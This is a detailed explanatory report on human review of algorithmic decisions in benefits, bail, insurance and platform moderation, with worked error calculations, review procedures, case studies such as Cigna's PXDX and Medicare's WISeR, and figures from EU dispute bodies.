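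In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. If we count only the rounds with wrong AI advice and adjust for differences between the groups, the figures are 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets also paid more attention to the quality of the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way.

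Kahn and colleagues think that military training and education about AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The adjusted figures account for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

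The training did not seem to make cadets more willing to accept good advice. They failed to switch to correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds, and the public failed to in 45.1%, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. These percentages are probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI advice and had nothing to change. Each cadet played five easy rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, which makes roughly 520 rounds with advice across all cadets, and the analysis covers 516.

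### Why some judges do better than the algorithm

Judges don't usually defer to risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign of over-reliance in their review, and in Virginia the scores influenced sentencing less over time. In the first randomised trial in a real court, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment tool followed them 70% of the time. Their error rate did not differ significantly from that of judges without the tool.

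This is only one trial, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses its data to show that the measured effect can depend on how the experiment is designed. For example, a judge who has already seen many high-risk scores may respond differently to the next one. Still, the judges in this trial departed from the software's advice in 30% of cases without measurably improving their decisions, which is a reason not to judge reviewers by how often they disagree with the software.

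Judges vary widely in how well they override algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's advice on bail. When the judges did so, 90% of them performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

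The successful judges seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues collected more information from the case reports and trained a model on it to predict what each judge would do. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the extra information helped predict the successful judges' decisions but not those of the others. The successful judges were more cautious about defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The less successful judges tended to jail people who had an address in another state, which reveals little about whether someone will misbehave. These explanations are tentative because the sample included only 62 judges.

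Other research suggests that judges pay too much attention to whatever stands out. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75% estimated risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The judges tended to be too lenient with high-risk defendants who faced a minor charge and too harsh with low-risk defendants who faced a serious one. A benefits reviewer could make the same kind of mistake by focusing on an applicant's manner or an odd-looking address and overlooking that 13 people live in three rooms.

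Reviewers may also follow software because it protects them from blame. Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. She attributes this to judges being less exposed to blame for a bad outcome when they follow advice. The same incentive would make benefits officials reluctant to reverse the software's refusals, since they could point to its advice if they wrongly upheld one but would have to defend a reversal alone.

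### When review reduces errors

Even a reviewer who finds many mistakes can increase their total number. Suppose that software gets a share e of its decisions wrong, and that reviewers look at all of them. They catch a share c of the wrong decisions and spoil a share s of the right ones. Review then removes c × e errors and adds s × (1 − e), so it reduces errors only if:

c × e > s × (1 − e)

The invented agency's software is wrong in 10% of its 20,000 refusals. If reviewers catch 30% of the 2,000 wrong refusals, they fix 600. If they also overturn 5% of the 18,000 correct refusals, they create 900 wrong grants, and the number of errors rises from 2,000 to 2,300. To reduce the number of errors at this error rate, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a correct one, but these reviewers are only six times as likely.

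As software improves, it becomes harder for reviewers to correct more errors than they introduce. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, they must be more than 99 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a correct one. Reviewers may also become less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies.

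The agency can make the condition easier to meet by choosing which refusals to review. The table applies the same 30% and 5% to the groups that the agency's triggers would separate.

| Refusals reviewed | Number | Wrong refusals | Fixed | Wrong grants created | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained models disagree | 3,000 | 900 | 270 | 105 | 165 fewer |
| Records conflict (further cases) | 2,000 | 300 | 90 | 85 | 5 fewer |
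| All the rest | 15,000 | 800 | 240 | 710 | 470 more |

The same reviewers help in the first group and do harm in the last only because the last contains so few mistakes. In practice, their performance would also vary between groups. Cases on which the models disagree may also be hard for people, while conflicting records may be easy to resolve with one telephone call.

### Whether both errors count equally

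The agency might reasonably accept 900 wrong grants to fix 600 wrong refusals, because going without a benefit usually harms a poor family more than an overpayment harms the agency. Wrong refusals are also likely to last longer, as most people never challenge them, while the agency can recheck the people it pays.

Suppose a wrong refusal does h times as much harm as a wrong grant. If we ignore the cost of review, it is worthwhile when h × c × e is greater than s × (1 − e). In this example, h has to be more than 900/600, or 1.5. Many people would probably put it higher for a benefit that pays for food.

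But wrong grants can also do harm by leaving people in debt to the agency or, if the budget is fixed, taking money from other applicants. The balance may be different in other fields, since a judge who wrongly releases a dangerous defendant puts other people at risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that strict and lenient judges may differ only in which mistake they consider worse. If an agency doesn't set how much weight to give each kind of mistake, each reviewer has to decide, so the same family could win or lose depending on who reviews the file.

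### What the experiments leave out

In many laboratory studies, participants see the same facts as the algorithm, so they can do better only by reasoning better from those facts. That is hard when the software has learned from thousands of cases. A complainant can change this by bringing new facts. When Bismillah Bee showed that the car in her file had a different owner, the officials in Telangana only had to check who owned the car, and did not need to be better than Samagra Vedika at matching names.

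Angelova's results are the best objection to this argument, because bail judges also know things that the algorithm doesn't, and most of them still did worse. New facts aren't enough if the reviewer can't tell which ones matter. But those judges had to predict what a defendant would do, whereas benefits refusals more often depend on facts that an official can check. The complainant can also point to the disputed entry and supply a document, so the reviewer doesn't have to search the whole file for something suspicious.

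Mistakes are probably also more common among refusals that people complain about than among refusals in general. If 30% of the people who complain have a good case, reviewers need to be only about 2.3 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one to correct more mistakes than they introduce. The reviewers in the worked example would easily meet that condition, and new evidence should raise the share of mistakes they catch. Green's claim that reviewers usually make things worse is therefore much better supported for blanket checks of software's output than for fresh review of complaints. But if the reviewer only rereads the original file, the experiments are a fair guide to the results.

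Unjust results are also hard to study in this way, because no later event, such as a new arrest, would show who was right. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, 149 of them medical. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they get used to the algorithm. A reviewer who is careful in the first week may be approving refusals out of habit a year later. Boredom could contribute. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts who checked AI-graded tests found going through them one by one frustrating and ineffective.

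### Institutional oversight and individual review

Green wants agencies to deal with these problems before they adopt an algorithm. Under his proposal, "institutional oversight," an agency would first have to justify in writing its use of the algorithm for a serious decision. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. Whether other uses were allowed would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

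| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or entirely software | People, with software only where research shows that it helps |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People, with software only where research shows that it helps | People alone |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that planned to rely on human oversight would have to show that the oversight works. It would test it in a laboratory, first on ordinary people and then on the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the staff after the launch. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the council's permission before using it.

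This would put responsibility on the people who choose the system. Telangana, for instance, would have had to produce evidence that its officials could spot false matches before relying on them to do it. The main drawbacks are delay and the risk that approval becomes a formality. Council members may be no better at questioning a vendor's figures than a clerk is at questioning a score. Green himself calls public participation in such decisions "an open challenge".

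Institutional oversight also can't replace individual review, and Green doesn't suggest simply removing people from the process. A council can decide that an error rate of 1% is acceptable, but that doesn't help the one person in a hundred whom the system gets wrong. A public meeting would not have revealed that Syed Ali pulled a rickshaw and did not own a car. If people have a right to be heard, as Lord Reed argued in *Osborn*, good average results don't satisfy it.

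Green's warning about false security still applies to an agency that keeps both. Before it presents human review as a reason to approve the software, it should measure how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they create, for instance by planting cases with known errors among the real ones. If the invented agency did this and found the 30% and 5% in the example, it would have good reason to stop checking every refusal, unless it considered a wrong refusal at least one and a half times as bad as a wrong grant. It could then spend the reviewers' time on complaints and on the 3,000 refusals where its models give different results.

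## How to carry out a review that can change the decision

Suppose 1,200 of the 20,000 people the invented agency refuses each year ask for a review, and 300 of those 1,200 have a good case. One request comes from a woman whose family lives in two rooms. The agency refused her because the vehicle register lists a van in her name, and she writes that the van hasn't run for two years. The rule excludes anyone who owns a vehicle, but a hardship clause lets officials make exceptions.

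### What a reviewer needs

In its draft guidance, the ICO expects anyone who reviews an automated decision under UK law to have the authority and discretion to change the result, and enough training to understand the system's outputs, limitations and risks. It also expects the organisation to give reviewers all the data and original facts that the system used, and to require them to consider any new evidence from the person affected.

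The reviewer should consider any new decision before the organisation applies it, so the agency can't rerun its software and send the woman the result. The agency can extend the one-month deadline for a complex request, but the ICO does not mention a backlog as a reason. The agency also can't reply that it checked a sample of refusals last month. In the ICO's view, spot checks don't satisfy this right, because the person affected has to be able to start the review.

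ICO's *Human review*, written for technical and compliance staff, adds that reviewers should have a manageable caseload, be independent, and be able to influence senior managers. A reviewer who meets all these criteria could still skim the file, so the agency also needs a review procedure.

### The steps in order

The agency should give the case to someone who had no part in the refusal. Because software made the decision, this mainly rules out the people who wrote the rule or run the system. Sending the complaint back to the team that handled the application would be cheaper, since they know the case and can fix a typing error in minutes, but on anything harder they would have to find fault with their own work. The agency could also use two reviewers, which the EDPS calls the four-eyes principle. One can check the other's conclusion, or both can decide independently. This roughly doubles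 the staff time, so the agency might keep it for refusals that leave a household with no income.

The reviewer then collects the file, which should show where each entry came from and what the data were when the software used them, since someone may have changed a record later. The reviewer also adds the woman's own evidence, perhaps a photograph of the van and a letter from a garage. Relying on the on-screen summary would save about ten minutes, but the summary contains only the data the software used, and the software has no field for a vehicle's condition. Leaving the woman to prove everything herself, as Telangana did with Bismillah Bee, would save staff time but shift the work to the person least able to do it.

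The reviewer should write down a first view, even a tentative one, before seeing the software's score or explanation. This can reduce automation bias. The EDPS describes a similar practice in radiology, where some clinicians judge an image before they see the system's recommendation. A complaints reviewer can't avoid all knowledge of the software's decision, because the complaint itself reveals the refusal and often the reason for it. But the agency can hide other details, such as a fraud score. Somebody has to prepare a file without them, and the reviewer must still look at the full output before deciding, in case the software found something they missed. Showing everything at once is quicker, but the reviewer may then just look for reasons to agree with the software.

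If the facts are in dispute, the reviewer should speak to the person. A 15-minute call could establish when the van broke down, what a repair would cost and whether anyone would buy it. The reviewer should also ask whether the agency ought to know anything else. If the file suggests another ground for refusal, such as income, the reviewer should raise it during the call. Otherwise the woman could win the argument about the van and still be refused on a point nobody had mentioned to her, as Bee was. Written questions take less staff time and suit people who can't answer the telephone at work, but they add weeks and favour those who write well. The reviewer can skip the call if a document settles the matter or the reviewer has already decided in the person's favour.

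The reviewer has to decide whether the woman qualifies on all the evidence. Whether the software made a reasonable decision with the data it had is a separate question, and the answer may well be yes even if she qualifies. Some doubt will often remain. Unless the law sets a standard of proof, the agency can derive one from how it weighs the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that she qualifies and h, as before, the harm of a wrong refusal relative to that of a wrong grant. The expected harm is h × p if the reviewer refuses and 1 − p if the reviewer grants, so the reviewer should grant the benefit when:

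p > 1/(1 + h)

If wrongly refusing a benefit is one and a half times as bad as wrongly granting it, the reviewer should grant it whenever the chance that the applicant qualifies is above 40%.

The reviewer's decision should take effect without anyone else's approval. Having reviewers make recommendations to a manager instead helps to keep decisions consistent and makes favouritism harder, but it adds delay, and the manager hasn't spoken to the person affected. An agency that wants a second opinion should require one whether the reviewer upholds or overturns the refusal, so that upholding it isn't the easier choice.

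In the written reasons, the reviewer should answer the woman's complaint by explaining whether they accepted that the van doesn't run and, if so, why that did or did not change the result. Standard paragraphs are faster and avoid legal mistakes, but a reviewer can send one without having thought about the van. A sensible compromise is to use standard text for the law and write the part about her circumstances from scratch.

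Finally, the reviewer records the evidence, their first view, the software's output and their reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with it. The ICO recommends logging every case in which a reviewer overrides the software, with reasons. But if reviewers must give reasons only when they override it, agreeing is less work, so they should fill in the same form either way. Recording only the outcome would save a few minutes per case, but the agency would struggle to prove that anyone had considered the evidence.

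### Mistaken assumptions about reviewers

The EDPS discusses 12 assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of human oversight. It focuses mainly on staff who monitor a system and can step in before a decision takes effect. The right-hand column of the table applies each point to the review of a complaint.

| Mistaken assumption | What the review needs |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was designed for | A check on whether this person's situation is one the designers expected |
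| It will pass unusual cases to a person | No presumption that a case is ordinary because the system didn't refer it |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | A first view before the reviewer sees the output |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | A full review even where an official approved the refusal |
| Staff have the authority to decide | Written power to reverse the decision |
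| People and machines work better together | Evidence that the agency's reviewers improve its decisions |
| Staff have the tools to override the system | A working way to correct the record and start payment |
| Explanations improve oversight | The underlying records as well as the explanation |
| Human oversight can make up for a poor system | Repairs to the system, so that reviewers don't meet the same fault every week |
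| Staff know what to do | Clear instructions on when to reverse |
| Staff are able to do it | Enough time, and few enough cases to stay alert |
| Staff intend to protect the people affected | Targets that don't reward refusals |

Some of the EDPS's examples come from aircraft and self-driving cars, where a person may have only seconds to take over, so they are less relevant to a reviewer who has a month. The points about authority and explanations apply more directly. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm. In an experiment that supports Green's warning about explanations, clinicians chose less suitable antidepressants after seeing wrong recommendations with simple explanations.

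Reviewers who rarely find a mistake struggle to stay alert. Airports deal with this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images and immediately telling screeners whether they spotted them. The ICO suggests a similar method, "mystery shopping", in which managers supply deliberately misleading information to test whether reviewers are really checking. Staying alert should be easier with complaints, since a quarter of those in the worked example are justified.

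### Hollow checks in practice

Much of the available evidence concerns human involvement, but the same weaknesses can make a later review hollow.

Most British employers who spoke to the ICO about their automated recruitment tools said that the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates. The regulator's *Meaningful human involvement* (2026) concluded that in practice these employers were making solely automated decisions. It gives the example of a tool that rates applicants red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates. The rejections of red candidates are automated because the manager only glances at those candidates before rejecting them.

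The manager in this example could see every candidate's answers and was free to choose a red one. The missing condition was real consideration of what the red candidates had written, which takes a lot of time. If 300 people score red, spending five minutes on each application adds up to 25 hours.

The ICO lets employers either give every candidate proper consideration or accept that some rejections are automated, in which case they must offer the legal safeguards. The second option takes less staff time, because staff need to read closely only the applications of people who ask for a review. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

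Uber's fraud checks were more substantial, at least as the company described them. Years before the Dutch regulator's 2026 fine, four drivers took Uber to court in Amsterdam for closing their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspected fraud, that specialist staff then investigated, and that two of them had to agree before the company closed an account. According to the law firm De Clercq, the district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

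The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. For three of the drivers, it found that Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and it saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The court said the staff's work was not shown to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. In the fourth case, Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and the court considered it plausible that a human had really intervened.

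The other three cases lacked a hearing and a record of what the staff had examined. Uber could not show that its staff had considered the evidence, though the ruling doesn't prove that they ignored it. An interview is also weak proof of a real review, because an employee can listen and then simply confirm the software's result. The interview also caused the fourth driver's claim for information to fail, while the other three won theirs, because the court interpreted the right to an explanation under the GDPR as covering only solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this reading as too narrow.

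The shortest reported checks come from Cigna, a large American health insurer. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PXDX, which checks each claim against a list of the illnesses for which the company will pay for that test or procedure. If the patient's illness isn't on the list, a company doctor refuses the claim. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening any patient files.

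Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and is used only after patients have been treated. It would not answer more detailed questions.

If the documents are accurate, the reviewers who refused the claims had neither enough time nor access to the file. One patient's appeal suggests that time and access are not always enough. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay for the test. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, a reason that would rule out anyone's first test. This reviewer had apparently looked at the records but did not seriously consider whether the test had been necessary. Seven months after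 the test, an independent doctor decided that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

Some American states require insurers' doctors to use their own judgement. Maryland's law on employers' group health plans requires doctors to be objective and flexible when they evaluate a case. The state's insurance regulator told ProPublica that this would be difficult for a doctor who was just rubber-stamping the software's output. California's regulations require a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims. Rules like these are more useful than requiring only a doctor's signature, which Cigna's refusals already had. But regulators can enforce them only if they find out what the doctor read and for how long.

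### Targets, penalties and pay

Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had handled, and it set target times for other work. Dashboards from early 2022 allowed four minutes for a prior authorization and four and a half for a decision about discharge from hospital, according to a later ProPublica report. Medical directors complained that they could not do the work properly in four minutes. Some control over speed is reasonable because patients suffer if requests pile up, but a target that counts only finished cases rewards doctors for deciding without opening the file.

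Targets also weakened human review in Australia. From 2016 to 2019, a government scheme known as Robodebt compared tax data with the incomes welfare recipients had reported, and sent people debt notices when the figures differed. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper review, partly because internal targets gave more weight to the number of notices than to their accuracy.

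Staff may also be afraid to disagree with the software. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but some local managers discouraged or banned this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The advisers also had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to override the system.

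The EDPS describes experiments in which 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. The invented agency's reviewers may therefore assume that their managers want fewer reversals, so the managers should tell them clearly that this isn't so. Rewarding reversals would be no better, because it would encourage reviewers to approve people who don't qualify.

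The incentive is stronger when a contractor earns money from refusals. In January 2026 the US government began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Private technology companies assess whether traditional Medicare should pay for certain procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, confirms in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that these companies receive a percentage of the savings and earn money only if they reduce "wasteful, inappropriate care".

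CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains the calculation. For a refused prior authorization, CMS starts with the average amount that Medicare spends on the procedure in the region. It then applies a discount, the company's payment rate and an adjustment for accuracy and speed. CMS has several safeguards against unjustified refusals:

- A licensed clinician must review every refusal.
- Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, at the company's expense, and can ask to discuss it with a clinician.
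- The company receives only one payment per patient for each service, and none if a resubmission or appeal overturns the refusal.
- CMS audits the companies' decisions and can cut their pay or remove them from the programme for inaccuracy.

Suppose a procedure costs Medicare $1,000 and the company receives 20% of the savings. The company earns nothing for an approval and $200 for a refusal that stands. If a resubmission or appeal overturns one in four wrong refusals, each wrong refusal still earns the company $150 on average, before the cost of handling resubmissions and any penalty. Losing an appeal only takes away the $200, which leaves the company roughly where an approval would have left it. The real deterrents to wrong refusals are therefore the audits and the cost of handling repeated requests.

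The payment document's safeguards also don't include a minimum time for the clinician's review. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics doubt clinicians will catch enough mistakes, given their heavy workloads and the risk of automation bias.

Early evidence justifies some concern. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March 2026 about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals that it questioned. The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for them. The EFF's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and refusals, and reports of harm to patients. *New More Perfect Union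 Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, adds that CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", with companies keeping up to 25% of the savings. Both the EFF and the newsletter oppose how the programme works, but the letters show that CMS itself found problems.

Researchers also compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch, and found that use of steroid injections in the spine fell by 15.0% and use of the other affected services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). They could not tell whether the missing treatment was wasteful or necessary, so the fall does not show whether the programme is working or refusing too much. Some of the treatment may have been wasteful, because CMS chose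 these services for their history of fraud and overuse, and doctors who charge for each procedure have an incentive to do too many.

CMS could instead pay a fixed fee for each review, whatever the result. The company would then gain nothing from a refusal, but it would profit from working quickly, so CMS would still have to check its accuracy. CMS would also no longer have a contractor that is paid only if Medicare saves money. For a public benefits agency, the fixed fee seems clearly better, because an applicant has little reason to trust a reviewer whose employer loses money by agreeing with her.

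### How long 1,200 reviews take

The invented agency allows an average of 45 minutes for each review. Collecting the file takes 10 minutes and forming a first view takes 8. Reviewers speak to three people in five for 15 minutes each, which averages 9 minutes per review. The decision takes 6 minutes, and the reasons and record take 12. The 1,200 requests therefore need 900 hours a year, a little over half of one full-time job. At two minutes each they would need 40 hours, or one working week, but reviewers would only have time to read the summary on the screen and choose a standard letter.

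At £30 an hour, the longer reviews cost £27,000 and the shorter, hollow ones £1,200. Suppose the longer reviews correct 240 of the 300 wrong refusals and the shorter ones only 30. The shorter reviews cost less per correction, at £40 against about £113, but the longer ones make 210 more corrections. Each of those extra corrections costs about £123, which is less than two weeks of a £100 weekly benefit.

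The agency also needs spare capacity. In an average month, it receives 100 requests, which take 75 hours to review, and one full-time reviewer has about 140 hours available. If a faulty data match leads to 300 requests in one month, that reviewer has only 28 minutes for each. Unless the agency had trained other staff in advance, it would miss the one-month deadline.

It can also spend the 900 hours unevenly. If 400 of the requests concern obvious mistakes in a record, reviewers might settle each in 10 minutes. That would leave just over an hour for each of the other 800, including the request from the woman with the van.

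## Taking a dispute to a tribunal, ombudsman or other outside body

Suppose the agency's reviewer believes the woman with the broken van but won't make an exception for her, because he thinks the hardship clause covers only illness. She needs someone outside the agency who can decide what the clause means, since more evidence about the van won't change how he reads it.

### What an outside body adds

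Outside bodies don't share the agency's targets or budget, and many can demand evidence. In the Amsterdam case, Uber lost to three drivers because it couldn't explain its fraud staff's work to the court. A driver who asked customer service about that work couldn't have forced Uber to answer.

Some tribunals can replace a refusal with their own decision. Some courts can only cancel the refusal and send the case back to the agency, which may then refuse again for better reasons.

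Published reasons help people who weren't involved in the case, because they show how a rule applies. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin that handles complaints about social media, publishes its decisions without names. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, argue that good reasons also help the person who complained. They may encourage someone with a strong case to go to court, and spare someone with a weak one the expense. (Eder and Russo work for User Rights.)

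### Choosing between the routes

For the woman with the van, a tribunal that can decide the case afresh is probably the best choice, because it could interpret the clause more broadly and grant the benefit. An ombudsman investigates poor administration, and would be more useful if the agency had ignored her letters. A data protection authority could act if the van belonged to somebody else or if the agency had refused her a human review, but it can't award benefits. Certified dispute bodies, which the EU created for users of online platforms, couldn't take her case.

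| | Who may apply | Cost to the person | Speed | Does the result bind? | Does it reach other cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court or tribunal | Usually the person affected, before a deadline | From nothing to heavy legal fees | Months to years | Yes | A higher court's interpretation guides later decisions |
| Ombudsman | People with a complaint about an organisation it covers | Usually free | Often months | Usually not | It can recommend a change of practice |
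| Data protection authority | People whose data the organisation uses, or a group acting for them | Free | Months to years | Yes, subject to appeal | An investigation can cover everyone affected |
| Certified dispute body | Platform users in the EU, including those who reported a post | Free in practice | 90 days, or 180 for complex disputes | No | Only through patterns that others act on |

The slowest routes can take longer than most people can wait. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union took an average of 16.9 months to answer questions from national courts, like those the Wiesbaden judges asked about SCHUFA (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). The person then has to wait for the national court to decide the case. The French drivers' complaint about Uber took six years to produce the fine of August 2026.

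Regulators also choose which complaints to pursue. Germany's regulator for online platforms received 2,033 complaints and opened 26 proceedings, according to PPC Land's *Germany's DSA enforcer*. One proceeding can cover many complaints, so these figures don't give a success rate. The regulator also sent 237 complaints to Ireland, where the largest platforms have their European companies, and such transfers add to the delay.

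The European Ombudsman, who deals with complaints about the EU's own administration, handled 3,490 cases in 2025, 54% more than the year before. Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* attributes part of the rise to AI tools that suggest the ombudsman to people looking for help.

Few of the people whom the invented agency wrongly refuses will reach an outside body. Its reviewers correct the decision in 240 of the 300 justified complaints. Suppose 100 of the people who lose their review go to a tribunal, 25 of them with a good case, and the tribunal rules in favour of 20 of those 25. Those 20 people account for only 1% of the 2,000 wrong refusals. The tribunal would help many more people if it ruled that the hardship clause covers more than illness and the agency applied the ruling to everyone in the same position.

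### Complaining to the platform first

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) provides a full sequence of remedies, from a platform's own complaint procedure to an outside body and the courts. It has applied in full since February 2024 and covers online platforms such as Facebook and TikTok, except those run by small firms.

Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, a platform that removes a post, stops a user's payments or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, any use of automation in the decision, and how the user can challenge the decision.

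Article 20 then gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, online and free of charge. People who reported a post that the platform left up have the same right. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Article 20(6) bars platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means and requires "the supervision of appropriately qualified staff".

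This right applies whether software or a person made the original decision, so a platform can't avoid it by adding a token human check. But the word "supervision" is weak enough that a platform could argue one employee overseeing a queue of automated answers is sufficient, although that would largely defeat the ban on solely automated decisions.

Users can't easily tell whether a platform obeys the ban. *Rights without reach* (2025) describes a test by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. Its lawyers reported 301 posts they considered illegal and made 134 internal complaints about the platforms' responses. In 2024, TikTok answered 76% of the complaints in exactly 30 minutes. HateAid suspects automation, which is plausible, but people could have made the decisions if a system released their answers every half hour.

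Internal complaints change many decisions. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports European Commission figures showing that users contested 165 million decisions in the Act's first two years and platforms reversed about 30% of them. HateAid's success rate was lower, falling from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. However, HateAid was asking platforms to remove other people's posts, while the Commission's figure also includes people trying to recover their own posts and accounts.

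### Going to a certified dispute body

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to any certified body that covers it. National regulators certify these bodies for up to five years at a time. Each body must be independent of platforms and users, have the necessary expertise, and not link its members' pay to the outcome.

Regulators and dispute bodies disagree about whether a user must complain to the platform first. The Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body* tells users they needn't. In RTR's *Jahresbericht 2025 aussergerichtliche Streitbeilegunggstelle*, the Austrian dispute body tells users they can apply once they have been through the platform's procedure. The Czech interpretation fits the text better, because Article 21 covers disputes about platform decisions "including" complaints that the internal procedure did not resolve.

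Both sides must take part in good faith, but the decision does not bind them. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that lawmakers dropped an earlier plan for binding decisions because experts feared it would privatise the courts. Users can still sue the platform at any stage.

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, among others. It first checks that it can take the dispute, then asks the platform for the post or, if the platform has suspended an account, for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Its staff decide whether the platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. This works well when the platform relied on a wrong record or misread a post. Someone who thinks the policy itself is unjust is less likely to succeed, because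 the Centre starts from the platform's rules.

If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may make a "default decision" in the user's favour. If the disputed post is still online, the Centre can view it through the link.

### What the dispute bodies have decided

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives a full breakdown for April 2025 to March 2026.

| Disputes at Appeals Centre Europe | Number |
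|---|---|
| Received | Over 24,000 |
| Eligible | 12,400 |
| Decided by default because the platform sent nothing | 7,378 |
| Platform's decision overturned after review | 1,714 |
| Platform's decision upheld after review | 1,193 |

The Centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. Including default decisions would raise users' apparent success rate to 88%, but nobody had examined whether the users in those cases were right.

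Even the 59% is too high for people challenging a decision against themselves, because it includes many complaints about other people's posts. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 63% of those complaints, but overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed and 35% of the account suspensions.

The system's main weakness is that the Centre cannot compel platforms to provide evidence, as disputes over account suspensions show. Suspensions can cost people their income, and users sent the Centre more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them, but it received enough material to decide fewer than 150. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post, or sent only the user's profile description. A court can rule against a company that withholds evidence and then enforce the ruling. The Centre can issue a default decision against a platform that does not respond, but this is a poor substitute for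 a power to demand evidence because the platform is free to ignore the decision.

The newest figures, from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), are higher. The Centre counted 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026 and overturned 74% of the decisions it reviewed. The mix of cases also changed, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that platforms got worse. Fraud and scams became the largest category in the second half of that period, and the Centre had overturned 80% of the first 45 decisions it reviewed in which platforms left such posts up.

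Over the same 12 months, the Centre asked Google for more than 850 items and received two. Google's YouTube had earlier claimed that it wasn't cooperating because the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, so that explanation is now harder to accept.

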